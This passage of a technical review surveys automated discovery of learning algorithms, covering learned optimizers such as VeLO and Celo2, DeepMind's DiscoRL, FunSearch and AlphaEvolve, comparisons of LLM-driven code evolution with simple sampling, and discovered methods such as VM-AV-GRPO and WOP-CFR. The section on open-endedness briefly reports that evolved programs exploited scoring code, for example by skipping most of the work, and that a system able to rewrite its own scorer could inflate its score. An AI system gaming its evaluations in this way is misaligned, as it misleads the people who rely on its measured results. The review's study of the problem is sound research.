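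The taxi program's learning rate, *a*, is a simple example. Starting from a weight of 0, one learning step moves the weight to 12*a*. The predicted fare is then 24*a*, and the loss is ½(24*a* − 6)². The slope of this loss with respect to *a* is 24(24*a* − 6), which is −86.4 when *a* is 0.1. The slope is negative, so a higher learning rate would have worked better. Raising *a* by a thousandth of 86.4 gives 0.186, and repeating this twice with the new slopes gives 0.223 and then 0.239, approaching the ideal value of 0.25.

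This slope is a meta-gradient, the gradient of the final result with respect to the learning rule. If a neural network, rather than a fixed formula, computes the update, the same method shows which way to adjust all of the network's weights at once. A program search that tried a learning rate of 0.1 would get only a score, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the rate.

### VeLO and its cheap successors

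*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used the most computing power of any work on this approach. It trained a neural network to act as an optimizer, which took about 4,000 TPU-months, or 333 years on a single Google AI chip. For every weight in the model being trained, a tiny network takes in the gradient and its recent averages and outputs a change to that weight. A larger network sets the tiny network's own weights based on each layer as a whole, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed.

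Exact meta-gradients are unstable over long training runs because a tiny change to the optimizer can make a run turn out completely differently. Metz and colleagues therefore estimated them by making small random changes to the optimizer, training models to completion with each version, and adjusting the optimizer towards the versions that ended with a lower loss. They calculated that learning an optimizer takes around 100 million times more computation than most supervised learning.

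VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. Without being programmed to, it increased its step size early in training and reduced it later, two techniques that human designers already used. But its step sizes could also differ by a factor of a million between layers of the same model, which none of the hand-designed optimizers that Metz and colleagues examined did.

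VeLO performed much worse on tasks unlike those in its training. It fell behind other optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned Adafactor that used a quarter as much data per step.

An independent test of VeLO on four tasks from a standard optimizer benchmark was also unfavourable (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*). Users must tell VeLO how long training will last, although it is supposed to need no tuning. Stating a shorter length let it reach the training target on one task but made it miss the target on another. Adam with default settings scored 1.00 for reducing the training loss and VeLO scored 0.19, where 1 means the fastest on every task.

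VeLO did better on data held back from training, scoring 0.71 against 0.49 for the best of the other optimizers. Rezk and colleagues suggest that it may have overfit less because it completed fewer steps in the same time. Four tasks are a small sample, but the comparison did not favour the other optimizers, since they had not been tuned.

Later researchers got better results on large models with far less computation. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (*Celo2*, 2026) trained their optimizer for 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ. Celo2 still outperformed VeLO on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the models used to train it, and was competitive with a well-tuned AdamW.

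Celo2's advantage over VeLO came from better human design. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, so its network learns only the update's direction and the user sets how large it is. It also uses Muon's matrix-based step. The comparison with VeLO is slightly uneven, because Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and ran VeLO in its self-tuning mode.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 with less than seven hours of training on a more powerful processor. Their optimizer first imitated a human-designed one, then gradually switched to reducing the loss in its own way. They also restarted many practice runs from a late point instead of the beginning, because learned optimizers tend to go wrong late in training. The optimizer trained to imitate Muon beat both Muon and AdamW on language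 models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW but did worse than Muon.

Sutton's supporters can reply that using human knowledge always works better in the short run. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately kept their training small, so their results don't show what the same design would achieve with as much computing power as VeLO used. But VeLO's computing power clearly did not make up for weaknesses in its design.

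### From toy worlds to Atari

The strongest evidence for scaling comes from reinforcement learning, where most algorithms depend on a value function, an estimate of future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether meta-learning could discover value functions without being given the concept. Each agent produced probabilities for its actions and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate network, the learning rule, processed 20 steps of the agent's experience backwards, then determined how to change the probability of each action taken and set target values for the 30 numbers.

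At first the 30 numbers were useless, because they could affect behaviour only if the rule learned to use them. After training in small grid worlds and other toy problems, some of them were high near rewards and spread to neighbouring positions, much as a value function does. The rule had also learned to correct earlier predictions using later ones, the central idea of temporal-difference learning. A version that received an ordinary value function and learned only how to change the actions did much worse on the training tasks. The full rule could also train agents on Atari games, although it had been trained on nothing like them.

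DeepMind then scaled up the approach. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. The discovery process repeats four steps:

1. Many agents each play their own game. As well as choosing actions, they make predictions with no preset meaning.
2. A shared meta-network, which starts with random weights, reads the agents' actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets for their action probabilities and predictions.
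3. Each agent adjusts its weights so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. The system measures how well the updated agents play, traces the result back through their updates to get a meta-gradient, and adjusts the meta-network to improve future agents.

When discovery ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and it trains new agents from scratch.

The first rule, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 conventionally corresponds to a human player. The agents were new to the games, but the rule had been developed on them, so the score does not measure transfer.

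Disco57 trained agents successfully on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on several other unseen benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack. The observations and actions in these benchmarks are very different from Atari's. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the state of the art on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in its training.

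For the second rule, Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks, bringing the total to 103 environments. Disco103 outperformed Disco57. Performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. This is evidence of returns to scale, but the extra variety may have mattered as much as the extra computation.

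DiscoRL used a lot of computing power, but far less than VeLO. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that it used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, equivalent to 14 years on a single core. Even if each core counts as a whole chip, that is less than a twentieth of VeLO's chip-hours. More computing power alone therefore can't explain DiscoRL's success.

### What DiscoRL discovered and what people supplied

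Oh and colleagues found that Disco57's free predictions captured information other than ordinary values, such as whether unusually large rewards were coming a moderate time ahead and how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. This goes further than the 2020 rule, which mostly reinvented the value function. One possible reason is that DiscoRL's agents already had a value function, so the free predictions were more useful if they tracked something else.

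*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) shows that Disco103 keeps much conventional structure. The agents still learn a value estimate from a temporal-difference target and reuse stored experience. They are neural networks that an ordinary optimizer trains with gradients. DiscoRL discovered what the agents should aim for, which is a large part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it had no way to replace backpropagation.

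Some of Disco103's apparent strengths may also come from these human-designed parts. In one of Luo's tests, the controls of a simple ball-catching game were reversed partway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN was still learning from a larger store of outdated experience, but slightly worse when Luo gave both methods equal storage.

### Learned networks and readable programs

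Disco103 is as much a learning algorithm as the four lines of the taxi program, because it is fixed, anyone can download it, and it trains new agents on tasks its designers did not choose.

A learning rule written as a formula or program is easier to check and reuse than one stored in a network's weights. A reader can compare Lion's formula with Signum's and see what is new, but can't search the literature for the roughly 200,000 weights in DeepMind's 2020 rule. Real and colleagues could read AutoML-Zero's programs, find the lines that set the learning rate by accident and repair them. A network has no such lines, and its weights don't give people a principle they could apply elsewhere.

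Researchers can still learn about a network by experiment. Disco103 keeps an internal memory throughout an agent's training, and Luo erased it after every update to see what it was for. Agents learned the ball-catching game with rewards a thousand times smaller or larger than normal when the memory was intact, but failed with much smaller rewards when it was erased. The memory evidently helps the rule adapt to small rewards, but it took a series of training runs to learn this one fact.

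Another option is symbolic distillation, which searches for a short formula that imitates the network. Goldie and colleagues compared this with other ways of meta-learning four parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, including a loss function and several optimizers. Symbolic distillation worked for the loss function, which had few inputs. It failed badly for an optimizer with many inputs, where the search produced formulas that were almost constant. The researchers did not try it on rules with memory, because a 20-step history of about 20 inputs would have given the formula more than 380 variables.

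The Lion researchers had suggested that formulas should generalise better than networks, and the study also tested this idea. Distilling a network into a formula rarely improved performance on new tasks, but distilling it into another network of the same size sometimes did, without further experience in the games.

Formulas proposed by a language model generalised well in some cases. When used for the loss function, they did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, their starting point. They also failed for the optimizer with many inputs. Goldie and colleagues concluded that training a network directly was the most scalable method and practically the only one that could use a large number of inputs. They ran each method only once per setting, so the finer rankings are uncertain. It is clearer that the network, which makes the best use of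 computation, is also the hardest representation to understand.

### Smaller budgets and unfamiliar settings

Gaspard tried DiscoRL's method on a much smaller budget, about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. Sixteen games generated by random neural networks replaced the human-designed ones. Discovery used 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, was better than its random starting point on all 26 games in the evaluation. These are the average scores on the six human-designed games, where higher is better:

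| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat GREMLIN on all six. Believers in scaling would expect this gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computation, since GREMLIN also had different games and smaller agents. Gaspard did only one discovery run, and the results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents trained with GREMLIN came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule.

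Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games. The test conditions were far from those in which Disco103 was discovered. The agents were small, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps instead of up to 200 million. A rule that performs best on a large benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a small problem.

Cooperation is another unfamiliar setting for DiscoRL, because all of its training involved agents learning alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 because the partner's improvement outweighed the Disco103 agent's decline. When paired with the partner's original, untrained version, the Disco103 agent did 0.12 worse than at the start.

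Disco103 did better in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, largely because the cooks got in each other's way. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In navigation, it also overtook MAPPO when training lasted eight times as long. Luo and Li acknowledge that the two systems differ in more than their learning rules, but the rule Disco103 uses was evidently useful well beyond the single-agent setting in which it was discovered.

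### Why program search may not gain as much

DiscoRL's improvement with scale does not show that a larger AutoML-Zero would find new learning rules. A meta-gradient can adjust a program's constants, but the search must find the instructions by other means, because edits to code are discrete.

Modern hardware also suits networks better than programs. Graphics processors are fastest when they do the same calculation on many sets of numbers, so they can run a thousand slightly different versions of one network faster than a thousand programs that each need a different calculation. Falling hardware costs, the basis of Sutton's argument, have therefore helped meta-learning more than symbolic evolution. Goldie and colleagues left direct symbolic search out of their experiments because it suits this hardware poorly, so their results do not measure how it would respond to more computation either.

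More computing power would probably make a program search's discoveries more general, because the search could test every candidate on more tasks and reject those that work only on a few. DiscoRL improved with more varied environments, as AutoML-Zero did with more teachers. Testing on more tasks would not, however, help the search reach a longer program that its earlier results did not lead toward.

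## How do language models change the search?

A language model can write a dozen connected lines of working code in one edit, so it can reach programs that random edits would almost never produce. But it learned to write code from human examples, which makes familiar ideas easier to reach than unfamiliar ones. Comparisons from 2026 suggest that the model and the people who set up the problem account for most of what these searches achieve, and that complex evolutionary methods often add little.

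### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and applied it to the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without any three points in a line. People wrote most of the program, including a loop that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it completes a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities:

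1. A database stores programs in separate groups called islands. FunSearch picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both programs in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of an empty third version.
3. A language model writes the third version.
4. The scorer runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting set. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or break the rules.
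5. The new program joins its island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. On a related problem, it raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound again to 2.2202, an increase more than four times as large as the first.

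AlphaEvolve keeps this loop but lets the model see and change much more. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
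| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, research papers |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Yes |

The longer tests help in scoring learning algorithms. Users mark which parts of their code AlphaEvolve may change, and the language model returns find-and-replace edits. AlphaEvolve is not public, but open systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work similarly. Another open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

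### A random mutation and a model's edit

Adding momentum to the taxi program takes three changes. Here *z* starts at 0 and *b* is 0.5:

```
e = y - p      # error
s = a * e      # scale by the learning rate
d = s * x      # change suggested by this example
z = b * z      # new: keep half of the running total
z = z + d      # new: add the latest change
w = w + z      # edited: used to add d
```

A random mutation usually makes one change, and none of these changes helps without the other two. The new lines have no effect while the last line still adds *d*. Editing the last line first stops the program from learning, because *z* stays at 0. If only the line that halves *z* is missing, the weight swings around 3 forever. With 1,620 possible statements per line, as in the earlier example, drawing all three at random takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

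A language model that has seen momentum in many training scripts can write the three lines together. Novikov and colleagues show a similar edit to a program that trains an image classifier. The model increased the number of blocks in the network from three to six, replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, and added weight decay. Its output included the explanation that AdamW is generally the better choice. The changes work together, but most practitioners would have tried the same ones.

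In Levin's formula, the language model supplies the prior. If the model writes momentum once in 100 attempts, it cuts the search by a factor of 43 million, or about 25 bits, compared with drawing lines at random. But if it would write an unfamiliar three-line rule only once in a trillion attempts, finding that rule takes over 200 times as many attempts as random drawing.

A bias toward human-like code can also help with unfamiliar problems. Symmetric cap sets are rare, but FunSearch tended to find them because short, tidy programs produce them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to both the model's training on human code and FunSearch's bias toward short programs. The bias toward human-like code therefore helps most when the undiscovered answer has the kind of structure that people like to write.

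### How far the searches stray

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems on mathematical and programming tasks, and used a language model to label every edit. The most common edits tuned numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors.

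The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and tuned only their constants, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole run. Much of the later search therefore achieved no more than an ordinary tuning method could.

More variety would not necessarily help. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks. Average novelty, measured as each candidate's distance from the nearest earlier candidate in the run, did not predict the final score. How often a model made small improvements was the best predictor, and it explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. Successful models gradually concentrated on one promising region, and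 novelty helped only once they had done so. In a search for learning algorithms that starts from AdamW or PPO, concentrating in this way would favour variants of the starting algorithm.

Separate runs can still arrive at different kinds of programs. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) used a language model to search for rules for how group members should share discoveries. Five runs explored distinct regions of the design space, and all five produced rules that beat the existing ones, by 33% on average. Designers also use methods that keep the programs varied. AlphaEvolve combines islands with a version of MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing programs by what they do instead of how they are written.

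All these measurements compare programs with each other rather than with the published literature, so they cannot show how strongly language models pull a search towards known ideas. The closest evidence is still Gupta and Pruthi's finding that experts traced many machine-written research proposals to existing papers, but that study did not involve a search. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, it is still debated whether such systems can find truly new algorithmic ideas.

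### Sampling without selection

If the language model supplies most of the useful ideas, a search might do nearly as well without evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods:

- Independent sampling asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best.
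- Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. It never favours programs with higher scores.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and received the same brief prompt. AlphaEvolve's published results are included for reference:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
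|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
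| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two.

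Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. AlphaEvolve did better than all three methods on five problems, probably with a much larger budget and more expert help. The gap was largest on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one. A good answer there usually extends an earlier construction, and a model that starts afresh each time tends not to build on earlier work. When Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's memory, so that the model always saw the initial program, it did significantly worse on both this problem and matrix multiplication.

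Together, these results suggest that showing the model earlier programs helps on some problems, while sophisticated ways of choosing them matter less. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses an even simpler method. Its system keeps only the best program so far, without islands or a program database, and makes one model call per step. It broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

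### The prompt and the problem

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests circles of different sizes with some placed in the corners, and recommends particular optimization routines from a scientific software library. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained minimal expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a researcher who compared two systems using different prompts could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a difference between the systems.

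How people formulate the problem can matter even more. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and then got stuck. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions and optimize them more easily. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as under the old formulation.

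### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers usually give evolution and sampling the same number of candidate programs, but an evolved candidate uses more computation because its prompt contains earlier programs and grows as the search continues. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

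They compared evolution with sampling on five tasks for each of the three strategies. They also reran the programs to catch any that exploited the scoring code, like the scheduler that skipped 99 transactions out of 100. Removing such programs reduced AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage on that task to 2%. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and 23 to 28% in three. Sampling was slightly ahead in the remaining one.

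All three large gains came from the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Editing a good arrangement keeps improving it, so starting over is wasteful. Sequential sampling also did better than independent sampling on this problem in the $20 tests, even though sequential sampling ignores scores. Some of evolution's advantage here may therefore come from letting the model build on earlier work rather than from selection.

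These margins probably understate what evolution can do with more computation. By the end of the comparison, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. Small margins can also matter, since a 0.01% gain can set a record in circle packing. Evolution's advantage in searching for a new learning algorithm depends on whether the search resembles Heilbronn, where many small steps each improve the score. AutoML-Zero's gradual repair of gradient descent suggests that some of these searches do.

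### Agents that run their own experiments

A score shows how well a program did but not why. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let the language model investigate why. Each island has its own agent, which remembers its earlier work and can run up to ten experiments before submitting a program to the official scorer. For comparison, they ran the system with only the experiments disabled.

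One task was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must choose a bin for each. The usual rule, Best Fit, picks the fullest bin with enough room. One agent generated 400 practice sequences and recorded where Best Fit wasted space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, where nothing could fit because the smallest item had a size of 20. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room it had left, and wrote a rule that favours placements that reduce this expected waste. On the hidden test, the agent's first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55% to 5.39%.

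Across three language models, experiments reduced the final excess by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. They also helped on a factory-scheduling task. Without experiments, the system did about as well as OpenEvolve, so the improvement came from the experiments, not from the agents' memory or freedom to choose which program to edit. A full run with experiments cost several times as much as one without, but never more than $4.50. At equal cost, experiments clearly helped on bin packing but not always on scheduling. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

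Unlike evolution in Valiant's model, the agent could look at individual cases, so better information may help a search more than better selection does. Practice data for bin packing takes seconds to generate, but an agent studying a learning algorithm would need to train models, which would limit how many experiments it could run.

### How open-ended are these systems?

AlphaEvolve can rewrite almost any program, so it restricts the form of the result less than AutoML-Zero did, but it has much less freedom in what it works on. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". People supply the starting program, the scorer and any background knowledge. Two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present those problems. According to *Intentmaking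 and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness, because the system cannot change the parts that most affect the results. The description seems fair for the systems they tested. For example, a search that cannot reformulate the uncertainty inequality will stay at 0.3521 however long it runs.

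Researchers have started to let the systems make some of these choices. AlphaEvolve can evolve its own prompts. The language model suggests instructions, and the system stores and improves them alongside the programs. Its results on matrix multiplication were worse without this. EvoX changes its rule for selecting programs during a run, but in the token comparison it beat sampling by about as much as the other two strategies did. Pelleriti and colleagues list other systems that evolve the solution space or a set of high-level strategies, which comes closer to reformulating the problem.

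The scorer is the hardest part of the search to hand over to a language model, because a system that can rewrite its own scorer can raise its score without getting better at the task. Searches already exploit scorers they cannot change. Three of the five scorers that Oved and colleagues examined accepted programs that skipped most of the work. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

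It is safer to fix the final measure and let the system change everything else. For example, in the new version of the uncertainty inequality, the programs searched a different space, but the resulting bound was still directly comparable with the old one. In a search for learning algorithms, the fixed measure could be the performance of large models trained with the new method. The system could then choose its own primitives, prompts and small tests, although there are few full-scale results to check them against.

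## What learning algorithms have language models helped to find?

Language models have helped to find several learning algorithms that perform better than the ones the searches started from. Nearly all are variations or new combinations of known techniques, and none contains a new principle comparable to backpropagation. The evidence for the gains varies. The best-supported discovery is a method for solving games like poker. One of the least supported is a change to how language models learn mathematics, and its main formula is the old formula in different notation.

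### Losses for training language models

An early example is DiscoPOP, from *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* by Chris Lu and colleagues (2024). Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and the loss function determines how each pair changes the model. Lu's group had a language model write new loss functions as code, trained a model with each one, and gave the scores to the language model that wrote them. DiscoPOP is a new blend of two existing losses, one logistic and one exponential, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model being trained already favours the better answer.

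Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, searched more of the training procedure with a system called POISE. They started from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

(reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

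If one answer earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect.

POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the variants, wrote the code and analysed each result to guide later proposals. The best variant raised the weighted average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5.

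The path to that variant is revealing. One of its ancestors measured the spread of rewards over a whole batch instead of each group, and the average fell to 44.2. The next variant, AV-GRPO, reached 50.9 with what Xia and colleagues call analytic-variance scaling, which divides by

√(average of the squared rewards − square of the average reward)

This is the textbook shortcut for calculating a standard deviation. In the example it gives √(0.125 − 0.125²), which is 0.33 again. The new scaling therefore mostly reversed the ancestor's change and restored GRPO's formula. AV-GRPO also set a minimum for the divisor, penalised badly formatted answers more heavily and weakened a bonus for varied output. Any real gain over GRPO must come from these changes.

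The final variant, VM-AV-GRPO, is more plausibly a new idea. It calculates the average and spread of scores from correctly formatted answers only, and gives malformed answers a fixed penalty. If malformed answers counted toward the average, they could lower it enough for a wrong answer to score above it, and training would reinforce the wrong answer.

The size of the gain is uncertain. VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 of the 30 problems on a 2025 competition exam, compared with 8 for GRPO, and that difference accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained in the weighted average. The search was also guided by this average, so the winning algorithm's score is likely to be an overestimate (the winner's curse).

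POISE showed that plain-language instructions can steer a search. When instructed to find a way to shorten answers, it found a variant that cut their length by 29% and still scored 51.7. This variant rewards brevity only in correct answers, and mostly on problems that the model usually solves.

### Two agents make the same change to Muon

Muon collects recent gradients in a matrix, then adjusts the matrix so that it is equally strong in all its main directions. The adjustment is approximate and works better if no direction dominates at the start. In 2026, two projects using language-model agents found that normalizing the matrix before this adjustment improves the result.

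In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an open question, whether Muon could perform better if it used as much optimizer memory as AdamW. Muon, like Lion, needs only half as much. The agent worked for more than 20 hours without human help and documented over 40 experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, using Semenov and colleagues' code for benchmarking optimizers.

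The agent's best version reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by about 5% relative to Muon. Normalization contributed about 3%, and weight decay, which the benchmark's version of Muon lacked, contributed about 2%. The agent separated the two effects because it was instructed to change one thing at a time. It also found a version that kept nearly all of the gain without using extra memory. The results held across random seeds, but only for one small model design and one dataset.

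The agent's literature search found three papers by people who had also added normalization to Muon, each in a different way. Zimmer and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the agent's combination is new.

In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write optimizers in a small programming language designed for the purpose, with a compiler that rejected invalid programs before any training. The search produced RS-MR, which rescales each row of the momentum matrix before applying Muon's adjustment. It then divides the update into blocks and shrinks any block that agrees poorly with the current gradient. The language had built-in operations for row normalization and Muon's adjustment, so the search only had to find the arrangement.

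On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR's loss was 0.57% lower than Muon's. With a typical tokenizer, this makes perplexity about 1.5% lower. RS-MR was ahead at every checkpoint and needed only 0.4% more optimizer memory.

The gain is uncertain for several reasons. The long training runs used to measure it were also used to help select RS-MR from the other candidates. The runs used only about three tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. AdamW's loss was 12% higher than Muon's, but the two differed little in careful tests by Wen and colleagues, so the settings may have suited some optimizers better than others. RS-MR's block adjustments can only make steps smaller, so Muon might also have improved with a lower learning rate.

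As with DQNReg, human researchers were exploring similar ideas at about the same time. An idea that several groups reach independently was probably easy to find, so the two changes to Muon are better evidence of usefulness than of originality.

### A better method for solving games

The strongest result comes from games with hidden information, such as poker. The standard method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), plays against itself and keeps a total of the regret for each action, meaning how much better the player would have done by choosing it. CFR then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, the player raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. The final strategy is an average over all rounds. Researchers measure its exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching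 to the best response.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to modify CFR+, a 2014 improvement on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). AlphaEvolve rewrote how regrets accumulate, how they become a strategy and how the strategies are averaged, and scored each program on four small games. Compared with seven human-designed methods, the winning program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, including the four used in the search.

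Li and colleagues then removed its features one at a time. The table shows how many times higher exploitability typically became:

| Feature removed | The four search games | The other games |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging for the first 500 rounds | 180,000 | 100 |
| Faster forgetting of negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| Prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Extra weight for some new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
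| Adjustment for volatility | 7 | 1.07 |

VAD-CFR is named partly for its adjustment for volatility, but that adjustment barely helped on new games. A simpler version, WOP-CFR, keeps only the first three features. Its exploitability was typically about 24% lower than VAD-CFR's on new games, but about six times higher on the games used in the search. Much of VAD-CFR's complexity was therefore overfitted to those games.

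The three remaining features are close to earlier work. Discounted CFR, from 2019, already shrinks negative regrets faster than positive ones. Its standard form halves them every round, whereas WOP-CFR starts by halving them each round and by round 1,000 is cutting them to a third each round. The prediction step resembles one in Predictive CFR+, from 2021. Statisticians also commonly discard early rounds, a practice they call burn-in. The cutoff of 500 rounds may be tailored to the test, which always lasted 1,000 rounds.

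WOP-CFR is therefore a new combination, but its gain is unusually large and well measured. A single AlphaEvolve run produced the algorithm, people simplified it, and the researchers tested it only on games small enough to analyse completely.

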